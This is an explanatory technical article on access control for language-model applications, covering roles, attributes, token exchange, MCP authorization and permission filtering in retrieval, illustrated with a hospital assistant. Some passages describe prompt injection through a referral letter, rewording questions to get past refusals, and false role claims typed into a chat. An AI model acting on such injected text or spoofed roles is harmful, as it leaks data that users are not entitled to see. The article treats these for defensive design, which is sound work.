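# Access control for large language model applications: roles, attributes and contextual authorization applied to model outputs

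## What do authentication, roles and attributes control, and what does a language model change?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may read, change or run what. Organisations have applied it to files and databases for decades. Many now let staff query those files through a large language model, a program that writes text in answer to a question, instead of opening records one by one. The rules about who may see what have not changed, but most access control assumes that the user receives a file, and the model gives them newly written text instead.

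Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a password or a staff card. Authorization decides what that person may then read or do. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, already distinguished the two, as does *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), which the US standards institute NIST published for federal agencies. The distinction matters because either can fail while the other works. A thief with a doctor's password passes authentication as the doctor, and every later check then applies the doctor's permissions to the thief. A billing clerk with a genuine login may still reach a diagnosis if nobody wrote a rule to prevent it.

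Take a hospital that gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can reach appointments, diagnoses, invoices and pay files. A ward doctor, a billing clerk and an HR officer all use it, and the hospital wants each of them to get this much and no more:

| Information | Ward doctor | Billing clerk | HR officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | yes | yes | no |
| Diagnoses | yes | no | no |
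| Invoices | no | yes | no |
| Pay files | no | no | yes |

Real institutions divide access more finely than a simple rule that billing clerks never see diagnostic codes. In an example from NIST, a health-insurance claims examiner needs billing and diagnostic codes plus a little demographic data. The patient's doctor needs the diagnosis and the referral but no payment or address details, and the patient's employer needs only the number of claims.

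The most direct way to enforce the table is an access control list (ACL), which names the users or groups allowed to use one resource. Each diagnosis would have a list of the doctors who may open it. Such lists are easy to understand but hard to keep current. The owner decides who gets access before any request is made, and as Hu and colleagues point out, someone must then remember to remove people. Otherwise, staff who move between departments accumulate access they no longer need.

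### Roles

Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a job between the person and the permission. NIST traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn. Four years later Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out its parts as follows:

- U, R, P and S are the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A permission is approval for a particular kind of access to one or more objects.
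- UA ⊆ U × R is the user assignment, the set of pairs that says who holds which role.
- PA ⊆ P × R is the permission assignment, the set of pairs that says which role carries which permission.
- Each session s belongs to exactly one user, user(s), who switches on some of the roles he or she holds: roles(s) ⊆ {r : (user(s), r) ∈ UA}.
- The session's permissions are everything that the active roles carry: the union, over all r in roles(s), of {p : (p, r) ∈ PA}.

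An RBAC rule for the hospital might allow any session with the ward doctor role active to read diagnoses. In the notation, this is the single pair (read diagnoses, ward doctor) in PA. When a new doctor joins, an administrator adds one pair to UA and doesn't need to change the records. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations which indicated that a role's permissions change slowly compared with the people who hold it. RBAC is appealing mainly because administrators can handle these frequent staff changes without redoing the harder work of deciding what each role may do.

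Roles also make it easier to find out afterwards who could do what. In Unix, one or two files list the members of a group, but finding out what the group may do can require searching the entire file system. With a role, it should be about equally easy to look up the members and the permissions.

Sessions support least privilege, the principle that every person and program should hold only the permissions needed for the task at hand. For example, a doctor who also administers the records system can leave the administrator role switched off during a ward round.

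Larger organisations usually add a role hierarchy, in which senior roles inherit permissions from junior ones. In Sandhu and colleagues' medical example, a physician may do everything a health-care provider may do, and a primary-care physician inherits from the physician. The hierarchy is a partial order on R, so two different roles cannot inherit from each other. If test engineers want to keep unfinished work from their supervisor, the model allows a private role from which the supervisor's role does not inherit.

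Constraints can cap the number of members in a role (a department has one chairman) or make two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody both orders goods and pays for them. These constraints depend on authentication. If one employee has two user accounts, both constraints fail, and the role model will not show the failure.

### Attributes

Roles are not enough when an access decision depends on something other than the user's job. The table lets every ward doctor read every diagnosis, which many hospitals would not accept. Suppose a hospital wants doctors to read only their own patients' diagnoses, and only on a hospital device. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each patient's doctors, a problem usually called role explosion. Six hundred inpatients would require six hundred roles, and someone would have to update them at every handover.

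Attribute-based access control (ABAC) works from a rule instead. The rule looks at attributes of the user, attributes of the resource, the action, and conditions in the environment such as the time, the place or the current threat level. Authorization that depends on circumstances of this last kind, or on the purpose of the request, is contextual authorization. Each rule is a Boolean function, meaning that it comes out either true or false. The hospital's ABAC rule, for user u, resource r, action a and environment e, would be:

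permit(u, r, a, e) = (u.role = doctor) AND (r.type = diagnosis) AND (u.id ∈ r.assigned_doctors) AND (a = read) AND (e.device = hospital)

*Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (More and Sural, 2025) uses the same rule format, with separate fields for user conditions, resource conditions, environment conditions and permitted operations. In its toy policy for a university library, science faculty may borrow journals during open hours. A request is allowed if it satisfies at least one rule and denied otherwise. Denial by default is safer because if the rules omit a case, a legitimate user such as a doctor is refused and complains, whereas allowing by default would cause a leak that might go unnoticed.

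Hu and colleagues observe that ACLs and RBAC are in a sense special cases of ABAC, because an ACL tests only the attribute of identity and RBAC tests only the attribute of role. An ABAC rule can admit any cardiology nurse without identifying which one, but the hospital then can't tell who read what unless it logs identities separately.

Attribute-based rules are flexible, but someone has to keep the attributes up to date. If the roster is late in recording that a patient has changed wards, a correctly written rule will still admit the wrong doctor. The rules are also hard to write. More and Sural asked several Gemini and ChatGPT models to infer compact ABAC policies from existing access decisions. The models could do this for small systems, but as the number of users and resources grew, their policies became less accurate and longer than necessary.

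The condition about the assigned doctor describes a link between a person and a record. Relationship-based access control bases every decision on such links, so a user may read a record if a relation like "treats" connects the two. Mandatory access control compares security labels on users and data, and individual users cannot waive them. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) uses NATO's labels in its design, so someone cleared only for Confidential material must not receive a document marked Secret, whatever their role.

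### One request, step by step

Software commonly splits access control between a decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request accordingly. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an OpenID Foundation specification, defines the messages that pass between them.

Suppose the ward doctor opens a patient's diagnosis at a ward terminal. The records application, which is the enforcement point, has the doctor's identity from the login. It sends the decision point four items: the subject (the doctor's identifier, perhaps with a department), the action (read), the resource (this diagnosis, with its type and assigned doctors) and the context (the time and device). The decision point looks up any missing attributes, evaluates the rule and returns "true", so the application shows the diagnosis.

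An hour later the same doctor tries again from a private laptop. The device condition fails, so the decision point returns "false". Under the specification, the application must not go ahead. The decision point's reply can include a reason for the refusal or a request for a stronger login.

Authors classify some of these facts differently. Gazitt and colleagues list a device identifier among the user's attributes, while More and Sural count the device type as part of the environment. This difference doesn't affect the doctor's access as long as the value reaches the decision point. How a system handles uncertainty matters more. Under the OpenID specification, a decision is either true or false, and a check that fails with an error counts as false. A draft of XACML 4.0, a policy language from the standards body OASIS, also allows the results "Indeterminate" and "NotApplicable", so the enforcement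 point needs a fixed rule for handling both.

All of this works only if the system checks every access to every resource. One path around the enforcement point is enough to defeat the rule, and a forgotten backup copy or a search index can provide it. Reusing an earlier decision to save time is a smaller risk, because the doctor's assignment may have ended since.

### What a language model does with text

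*LLMAC* (2026), a paper on using language models for access control, describes these models as neural networks that learn from large datasets to predict sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Özgür and Uygun's example, the model is given "My favorite food is a" and predicts "Döner", then predicts the next word from the longer text.

The prompt is the text an application sends to the model for one answer, and the user's question is often the smallest part of it. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) divides the input into the user's question, outside material and the tools the model may call. Applications commonly add standing instructions from their operators. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. Any text within that limit can influence any part of the answer.

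The hospital's information can get into an answer in two main ways. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) doesn't change the weights. Instead, the application searches a document store for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt. Özgür and Uygun give the example of a model whose training ended in 2023, which can report on the 2024 European football championship only if a search supplies the news. Patient records change by the hour, so a hospital would normally use RAG for them.

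Prompt injection is text in a document or message that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Instructions and documents reach the model in the same stream of tokens. The application can mark where a document begins and ends, but the model has only learned to treat the marked text differently and sometimes fails to. If a referral letter from outside the hospital contains a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of the doctor, the assistant might act on it.

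### What the model changes

When a user requests an object from a file server, the server checks the object's access control list (ACL) and either returns the object unaltered or refuses. A language model writes new text instead. Suppose a billing clerk, who may read a patient's invoices but not the diagnosis, asks an assistant why the March invoice was so much higher than February's. The patient had an operation in March, and the diagnosis explains why it was needed. If the model has both the invoices and the diagnosis in its prompt, it will quite likely mention the diagnosis because that answers the question. The clerk has then learned the diagnosis without opening a forbidden file, from a sentence that has no owner or ACL because the model has just written it.

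The RBAC model already allows a permission to cover a single field of a single record. But a permission attaches to an object, and an answer drawn from several objects needs a rule for combining their restrictions, which finer permissions alone do not provide.

The model also has no built-in way to identify the user. *Chain-of-Authorization* observes that models often use all the information available to them without recognising access boundaries. The application can write "the user is a billing clerk" into the prompt, but the model processes this as text like the rest of the prompt, and whether it changes the answer depends on the model. A decision point, by contrast, must apply the role attribute in its rule.

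Ordinary safety training does not provide access control, because it teaches a model to refuse certain requests from everybody. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and it seems right. The assigned doctor may ask "What is this patient's diagnosis?" but the clerk may not, and a model cannot tell from the wording alone whether to answer.

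The ABAC rule above ignores how a request is phrased, so the same attributes always give the same decision. A language model, however, may answer a question it previously refused because the user reworded it. More and Sural call it widely known that model performance is highly sensitive to how a task is presented. That is a general remark, not a measurement, so it doesn't show how often rewording turns a refusal into an answer.

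For these reasons, many systems keep the decision in ordinary software outside the model. *Permit* (2026) describes the common pattern for RAG, in which the application either filters the retrieved documents before they reach the model or removes sensitive fields from the finished answer. The paper criticizes these external methods as too coarse, but that criticism may be biased because the paper proposes a competing method that works inside the model. An enforcement point could sit at several places between the login and the reply, and the choice matters a great deal for the clerk's question. If the diagnosis never enters the prompt, and the model did not learn it in training, rewording the question cannot make the model repeat it, though the model might still guess it from the name of a drug on the invoice.

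## How does the user's identity reach the point where access is decided?

To keep the diagnosis out of the prompt, the software that searches the hospital's records needs to identify the user as a billing clerk. The clerk proves their identity once, at login. The question then goes through several programs before one of them opens a record, and any of these programs can forward the clerk's identity, replace it with its own or lose it.

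### From login to reply

Designs vary, but the clerk's question about the March invoice would typically pass seven places where software can allow or block something:

| Place | What happens | What a check there can use |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The clerk signs in to the identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. | It has the account, its groups and the device, but no question yet. |
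| Signed token | The identity provider issues a signed record of the login. | It also has the name of the application the clerk wants to use. |
| Application server | The assistant's own software verifies the token and accepts the question. | It has the verified identity and the wording of the question, but no records. |
| Retrieval | The application searches the document store. | It has each record's type and ACL, and the clerk's identity if the application passes it on. |
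| Model | The model writes an answer from the prompt. | It has the whole prompt, including any statement about the clerk's role, but only as text. |
| Output check | A program inspects the finished answer. | It has the wording and perhaps the clerk's role, but often not the record behind each sentence. |
| Reply | The application displays and logs the answer. | It has the destination, such as the clerk's screen or a channel that colleagues can read. |

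An assistant that can also take actions, such as issuing a refund, has a further enforcement point at each tool. Retrieval is the earliest point where software can compare a verified identity with an individual record, before the model has read anything. This makes it the most valuable place to check access, provided the identity reaches it.

The token is what carries it. A common format is the JSON Web Token, a short list of named fields with a digital signature. The clerk's token might contain these:

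- iss, the issuer: the hospital's identity provider
- sub, the subject: the clerk's staff identifier
- aud, the audience: the assistant, which is the only program that should accept this token
- exp, the expiry time
- scope, the permissions that the token conveys: asking billing questions

The identity provider signs the fields with a private key. Any program with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered them since. If the clerk changed the staff identifier to a doctor's, the signature would no longer match and the application would reject the token.

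A role stated in the chat has no such protection. The clerk can type "I am the doctor treating this patient", but the recipient can't verify that claim as it could a credential. Copying the clerk's true role from the token into the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the model then has two conflicting statements and may follow the wrong one. To be safe, the decision point should take the role from the token or the staff directory, never from the conversation. This also applies when the model fills in the search form, because if the form has a "user ID" field, text typed by the clerk can end up as the identity on the query.

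### The application as confused deputy

In a common design, the application server does not pass the clerk's identity to the store. The developer gives the application a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and lets it read every record because some user will need each one. When the application requests a diagnosis, the store checks whether the service account may read it, and returns it because the account may read everything. The hospital's rule against clerks reading diagnoses is still in force, but the store never applies it because the query identifies only the service account.

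The application has become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not write to. As UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture explains, a user could name the billing file as the output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler held authority from both the user and the administrator, and nothing in the request showed which one it was using.

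Tymshare's compiler failed because a user named a file that no honest user would have chosen, but the hospital's assistant can fail even when the clerk only wants to know why the invoice went up.

An application that uses a service account can still prevent a leak by looking up the clerk's role and adding a filter to every query. But the protection then depends entirely on the application's code, and one search function without the filter is enough to expose the diagnoses. RAND's *Access Controls* guide passes on advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, to verify that authorization checks happen in the correct location. The store's log also records the assistant as the reader of every diagnosis, so an investigator must match it against the application's log to find out who asked. An audit of agent software, described in the section on tools, found programs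 that drop the sender's identity.

### Passing the identity on

The application could forward the clerk's token to the store so that the store can identify the clerk, but the store would then have to accept a token whose audience is the assistant. If the store accepts tokens meant for other programs, it will also accept tokens stolen from those programs.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, forbids its servers from forwarding tokens in this way. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. Forwarding can bypass controls such as rate limits, and the receiving service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong source. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can use the token at the others.

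Exchanging the token avoids these problems. The method belongs to OAuth, a family of standards through which a program obtains limited access on a user's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the request and the response. For the clerk's question, the exchange could work as follows:

1. The application receives the clerk's token and checks its signature, audience and expiry.
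2. The application sends this token to the authorization server, the service that issues access tokens, and proves its own identity as well. It names the invoice store as the target and asks only for permission to read.
3. The authorization server verifies the token and checks whether the assistant may act for this clerk. A field in the clerk's token, "may_act", can name the programs that may.
4. The authorization server issues a new token that works only at the invoice store and expires soon. In Jones and colleagues' main example, it lasts sixty seconds.
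5. The application queries the store with the new token, and the store applies the clerk's own permissions. It returns the February and March invoices.

If the application tries to fetch the diagnosis in the same way, the authorization server or the records store rejects the request, because the clerk is not authorized to see it.

The new token can identify the clerk alone, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation, or the clerk and the assistant together, which they call delegation. Under impersonation, the store cannot distinguish the assistant from the clerk. A delegation token names the clerk as the subject and puts the assistant in a field called "act". Delegation suits a hospital better, because its log then shows whether the clerk opened a record in person or the assistant fetched it. It also lets the store apply a stricter rule to the assistant:

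permit = (the clerk may read the record) AND (the token's scope covers it) AND (the assistant may handle it)

With a plain service account, only the last condition is left.

If the request passes through several programs, the token can list them all in nested "act" fields. However, only the subject and the current program count in the access decision, and the earlier programs are listed for the record. A store therefore can't follow the standard and also use this list to refuse every request that has passed through an untrusted program.

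The exchange can still produce a token with more permissions than the application needs. An application that requests read and write permission at both the invoice store and the appointment store is requesting all four combinations, even if it only needs to write appointments. The standard also does not link the new token to the old one, so cancelling the clerk's login does not automatically cancel tokens already obtained from it. Sixty seconds of leftover access is tolerable in most settings, but the token in another of Jones and colleagues' examples lasts an hour, which is a long time if the hospital has just dismissed the clerk.

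All of this also depends on the store having permissions for individual users. A search index built from copied documents may have none, in which case the system can't use even a correct identity to decide access.

### Long-lived keys and shared passwords

Developers often skip these steps and give the application an API key, a secret string that it sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision), says this is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. But a static key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. It also usually gives access to everything the service offers, and people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

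A key of this kind weakens every later check, as a stolen password does. If the clerk finds and uses a key that the hospital issued for a doctors' application, the retrieval filter admits diagnoses, an output check based on role lets them through, and the log attributes the requests to the doctors' application. Because the key does not expire soon, this can continue until somebody notices.

Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from theft, but most are still bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the legitimate program, so a copied token is useless without that key.

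Users create a similar problem when they give an agent their own password, which NIST describes as a common pattern. The store then applies the right permissions, but it cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the agent deletes an invoice, the log attributes the deletion to the clerk.

### Permission to use a whole model

The coarsest control decides only whether a user may call a particular model or endpoint (the network address at which a program reaches the model). The data company Snowflake made such a control generally available in April 2025 for the models in its Cortex service. According to Snowflake's *Role-Based Access Control for Cortex LLM Models* (2025), administrators grant or revoke access to individual models through roles. In its documentation, Snowflake gives cost as the reason for limiting access to specific models. A hospital, for example, could reserve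 an expensive model for doctors and give clerks a cheaper one.

Administrators could at first combine roles with an allowlist of models permitted across the whole account. A later Snowflake notice, *CORTEX_MODELS_ALLOWLIST no longer controls model access (Enabled by default)*, makes roles the standard mechanism, except for some reader accounts. The notice tells administrators not to test the change under the top administrator role, because that role always has access to every model.

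Even this simple control can have gaps. Snowflake extended full enforcement of its model rules to functions including transcription, translation, summarisation and document parsing only in 2026, so before then an administrator who had restricted a model could not assume that the restriction applied everywhere. By default, every user in an account also has the general privilege to call AI functions unless an administrator revokes it, according to Snowflake's *Privileges and model access for Cortex AI Functions*.

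A model entitlement can't let the clerk see the invoice but not the diagnosis, because it only controls whether the clerk can use the model, and the model answers from whatever the application has put in the prompt. Snowflake's search feature accordingly requires separate privileges on the search service and on the database and table behind it. Entitlements are more useful when the model itself is sensitive, because the hospital trained it on diagnoses or because its abilities are dangerous enough that the company selling it verifies customers first.

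### Where the standards stand

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, published the token exchange standard in January 2020, well before most organisations had an assistant to connect. The standard leaves much unspecified, including what a token must contain and which programs to trust. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications give no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different types of token. That proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

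MCP has moved faster, with its latest revision released on 28 July 2026. At the time, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month. Authorization remains optional. Where a server reached over the web supports it, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send a token with every request, and the server must verify that the token was issued for that server. If the token's permissions are too narrow, the server should reply with the permissions required. The client can then request a new token, normally with both the old permissions and the new ones. This avoids repeated approvals but lets permissions accumulate over a long task.

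These rules cover the step from the assistant to the MCP server, but the clerk's records are usually in a data service behind that server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that service, issued by the service's own authorization server, but does not prescribe how the MCP server should obtain one on the clerk's behalf. tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), an engineer's blog post from May, says that every enterprise integration uses an improvised solution for this step. The July text does not appear to resolve this, so a hospital can follow the protocol fully and still have a server that reads the records through one powerful service account.

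The protocol's security text also describes another confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers connect many client programs to an outside service under a single fixed identifier. If the service has stored the user's earlier approval of that identifier, it may not ask for consent again when a malicious client connects through the server. Such servers must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

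For organisations, the larger change came in June, with an extension that lets the identity provider control which MCP servers each employee can reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced the extension as stable, with Okta as the first supported identity provider. When the clerk logs in, the assistant requests a signed statement from the identity provider, addressed to the invoice server. The identity provider issues it if the clerk's groups, role and any conditions on access allow it. The assistant then exchanges the statement for an access token at the invoice server's authorization server. If the assistant requests a statement for the patient-record server, which the clerk isn't allowed to use, it gets an error and never receives a token for that server.

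This uses the hospital's existing roles without a consent screen for each tool. However, InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the extension controls only whether a client may connect and with what scope, and does not inspect what passes through afterwards. If one server holds both invoices and diagnoses, that server has to distinguish between them.

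The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* documentation also states that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. That seems too strong for tokens already issued, which may work until they expire unless the server also receives notice of the revocation. The format of the signed statement isn't final. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) define it in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, an IETF working-group draft that reached its fourth numbered revision in May.

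NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project to apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents in enterprises. The project would link each agent to a specific user and track the sources of its data. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), still describes a demonstration as one option under consideration.

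Even a finished NIST guide might not cover the hospital's assistant, because Booth and colleagues put RAG outside the project's scope. They do write that NIST wants advice on how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and on whether the user may see the combined response. The clerk's invoice question raises the same problem.

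## How is retrieval limited to what the user may read?

The document store still has to use the clerk's identity after receiving it, because the search that most RAG systems run doesn't take identity into account unless somebody adds a check.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual procedure. The application cuts each document into chunks, passages short enough to be useful in a prompt. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the clerk asks a question, the same model converts the question into a vector q, and the store looks for the chunk vectors d that are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

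sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The store returns the k chunks with the highest scores, often after a second model has reordered them, and the application adds their text to the prompt.

The formula has terms for the question and the chunk, but none for the user. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that similarity determines which documents are relevant, not whether the user may access them. The clerk's question about the March invoice is close in meaning to the invoice and to the note on the March operation, so an unfiltered search may well return both.

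*Securing the Agent* (2026) found that unfiltered search leaked data across tenants (customers or departments sharing one system) in 98–100% of probes. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested unfiltered search on the stored memories of AI assistants instead of office documents, and found forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 prompts.

### Filtering before the search

The most direct remedy is to remove forbidden chunks before ranking anything:

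1. When the application indexes a document, it copies the document's ACL into a field stored beside every chunk.
2. When the clerk asks a question, the application takes the clerk's groups from the verified token or the staff directory.
3. The store limits the search to chunks whose ACL includes at least one of those groups.
4. The store ranks these chunks by similarity and returns the best k.

The search never ranks the operation note, however well it matches the question. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, none of the 200,000 prompts assembled this way contained a forbidden item. The filter also raised the share of relevant, permitted items that appeared in the top five results by about 30 percentage points over unfiltered search, because forbidden items no longer took up places.

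Comparing the question with every vector is slow, so large stores rarely do it. Many use an index that links each vector to its near neighbours, and the search follows these links to closer and closer matches. If the clerk may read only a few of the chunks, most of the links lead to forbidden ones, and the search can run out of permitted neighbours before it finds the best match. For a user with few documents, the store can compare the question with all of them. For larger collections, researchers have built indexes that take the filter into account, such as ACORN.

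### Filtering after the search

Filtering after the search is easier to add to an existing system. The store ranks all the chunks and returns the top k, and the application then drops any that the clerk may not read.

Suppose the clerk may read 5% of the documents, and permission is independent of relevance. Each result then has a 0.05 chance of passing the check. Of the top 20, one passes on average (20 × 0.05), and the chance that none passes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When none passes, the assistant has no documents to work from, even if the store holds many useful ones ranked 21st or lower.

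The application can ask for more candidates. Ten usable results require 10 / 0.05 = 200 candidates on average, but with exactly 200 the clerk would still get fewer than ten about 45% of the time. To get at least ten usable results 95% of the time, the application needs about 310 candidates.

*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) fitted a similar relationship to a real index. Recall, the share of the correct results that the search returns, at first grows in proportion to n × s / k, where n is the number of candidates examined, s the share of documents the user may read and k the number of results wanted. If a user may read half as many documents, the search must therefore examine twice as many candidates to reach the same recall. *HoneyBee* gives 1,000 candidates as a typical upper limit in databases such as pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension. Under the independence assumption, a user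 who may read less than 1% of the documents would get fewer than ten results on average even at that limit, unless the database searched in further rounds.

Permission and relevance are rarely independent, though, and Zhong and colleagues leave this out of their model for simplicity. A clerk mostly asks about billing, so the best matches are mostly invoices, which the clerk may read. The filter discards the most matches when the clerk asks about clinical matters, as in the March question. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* found no difference between filtering before and after retrieval, but each of its test histories contained only eight distracting items, too few to fill the window of twenty candidates.

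Filtering after the search can also be less secure, depending on what happens between the search and the check. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites a study in which this design exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, however, the same order of steps let no forbidden item into a prompt. The two studies probably count different things. Any system that searches first will load forbidden chunks into the application's memory, but a working filter removes them before the model reads them. The danger is that the chunks reach something else before they are filtered out, such as the re-ordering model or an error log.

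The check itself can also fail. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in a filter written in application code and found leaks in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%). There were no leaks when PostgreSQL applied the rule instead. Because the bugs were simulated, this rate does not indicate how common such bugs are in practice.

A short list of results can also reveal that restricted material exists. If a search for a named patient normally returns ten chunks and this one returns two, the clerk may guess that eight were withheld. An application can hide the shortfall by fetching more candidates until it has ten that the clerk may read, but this slows the search.

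### Separate indexes for roles

A third design builds an index in advance for each role, containing everything that role may read. When the clerk asks a question, the application searches the index for each of the clerk's active roles and merges the results by score. The billing index contains no operation notes, so the search needs no filter. The application must still choose the right index, because one wrong entry in the routing table would give the clerk access to everything a doctor may read.

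Keeping a separate index for each role duplicates data, because an appointment that both doctors and clerks may read goes into two indexes. Zhong and colleagues measured this duplication on a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index. One index for each combination of roles that users actually held took up to 408 times the storage and was only slightly faster.

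HoneyBee balances search time against storage. It starts with one partition containing every document and repeatedly splits the largest partition. At each split, it chooses the roles that would save the most search time per unit of added storage, moves them into a new partition, and copies any documents that both partitions need. It stops when it reaches the storage limit set by the administrator. A routing table then lists the partitions to search for each user.

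HoneyBee's benefit depends on how an organisation's permissions are structured. With permissions arranged as a tree, as in a company divided into departments and offices, it answered queries up to six times faster than a shared index with a filter and used 1.4 times the storage. With randomly assigned permissions, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage, because few roles had documents that could be cleanly separated. A hospital's permissions are probably closer to a tree, although staff who work across many wards would make them less so.

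The partitions need little maintenance because roles change slowly. A new clerk requires only a new line in the routing table. After several roles were added, however, the incrementally updated partitions became slower than freshly built ones.

HoneyBee's partitions save time, but the system still filters results by permission because most partitions serve several roles and contain documents that some of their users may not read. Full separation makes more sense between tenants that share almost no documents, such as two hospitals using the same supplier, because there is little to duplicate and a leak would be especially serious.

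*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* examines a more experimental way to separate documents, which transforms the vectors so that documents under different policies no longer appear similar. This can prevent retrieval across policies in normal use, but it doesn't guarantee that the documents stay secret, because someone who observes enough of the system's behaviour may be able to learn the transformation.

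### Permissions that go stale or get lost

All three designs rely on a copy of the permissions, which can become outdated when the original changes. Suppose the index copies ACLs from the records system every night at 2 a.m. If a doctor stops treating a patient at 9 a.m., the doctor can still retrieve that patient's records through the index for another 17 hours.

When the copied permissions are out of date, access that should have ended is a more serious error than missing access, because nobody is likely to complain about it. The application can therefore use the copied permissions to narrow the search, then check the current permissions in the records system for the few chunks it is about to place in the prompt. This second check catches access that has ended, but it cannot restore documents that the outdated filter left out.

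It also helps to store group names in the index instead of lists of people. If the ACL stored with each chunk contains "cardiology team" and the application looks up a doctor's groups when the doctor asks a question, a change of team takes effect without an index update. A change to the document's own ACL still requires updating every chunk. If a file has sixty chunks and the update job stops after forty, the last twenty remain readable under the old ACL.

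The gap between updating a document's metadata and updating its vector can be very small when one system controls both. *Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds in a split system, and none when one database changed both in a single transaction. This was a controlled benchmark, and the gap grows under heavy load, according to the paper. Connectors that copy permissions on a schedule can be hours behind.

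Deletion has the same problem, because some indexes only mark a deleted vector as gone. Liu and colleagues describe research showing that such vectors can stay in the index until someone rebuilds it, and that until then an attacker with access to the index can partly reconstruct the text.

Chunks can also lose their ACL altogether. The ACL is attached to the file, but the search returns passages, so every program that cuts, cleans, translates or summarises the file has to copy the ACL to its output. If any step keeps only the text, the resulting chunks have no ACL. The filter should deny access to these chunks, in line with denial by default. If it instead removes only chunks marked as restricted, everyone can read the unmarked ones.

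Saved answers also need access checks. To save money, an application may store the answer to a common question and reuse it. If it files the answer under the question alone, the clerk can receive text that the model wrote for a doctor, because the application runs no search for the filter to check.

### Graph retrieval needs a check at every hop

Some systems add a knowledge graph, a network that links passages to the people, places and things they mention. The graph helps when an answer is spread across several documents. The system finds a few passages by similarity, identifies the names in them, and follows links from those names to other passages.

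The clerk's search correctly returns the March invoice, which names the surgeon. Retrieval could then follow one hop in the graph from the invoice to the surgeon's entry, and a second from there to the operation note. If the application filtered only the initial search, the note would enter the prompt without any check that the clerk may read it.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents from four tenants, and a user from the engineering tenant with clearance for internal material. Vector search with a permission filter put no unauthorised items into the prompt. With graph expansion, 95% of 350 ordinary questions brought in at least one unauthorised item, and on average 16 of about 110 items in the prompt were unauthorised. Nobody had planted anything in the documents or worded the questions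 to cause a leak.

Every leak in the synthetic test occurred at the second hop. Thornton attributes this to the structure of the graph, which connects passages through shared names that belong to no tenant. Many of the links came from shared staff, compliance standards and computer systems, but many also came from dates and sums of money that the software had picked out as names. Removing the deliberately shared names therefore hardly helped, and 93% of questions still leaked. A better embedding model made leaks slightly more frequent because it found more relevant passages, which mentioned more names.

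The rate was 70% for emails from the energy company Enron but 9% for companies' annual reports, whose standardised language connects fewer passages across industries. The rate for a hospital's records may well be closer to that of the Enron emails, because the same doctors, wards and drugs appear in thousands of files.

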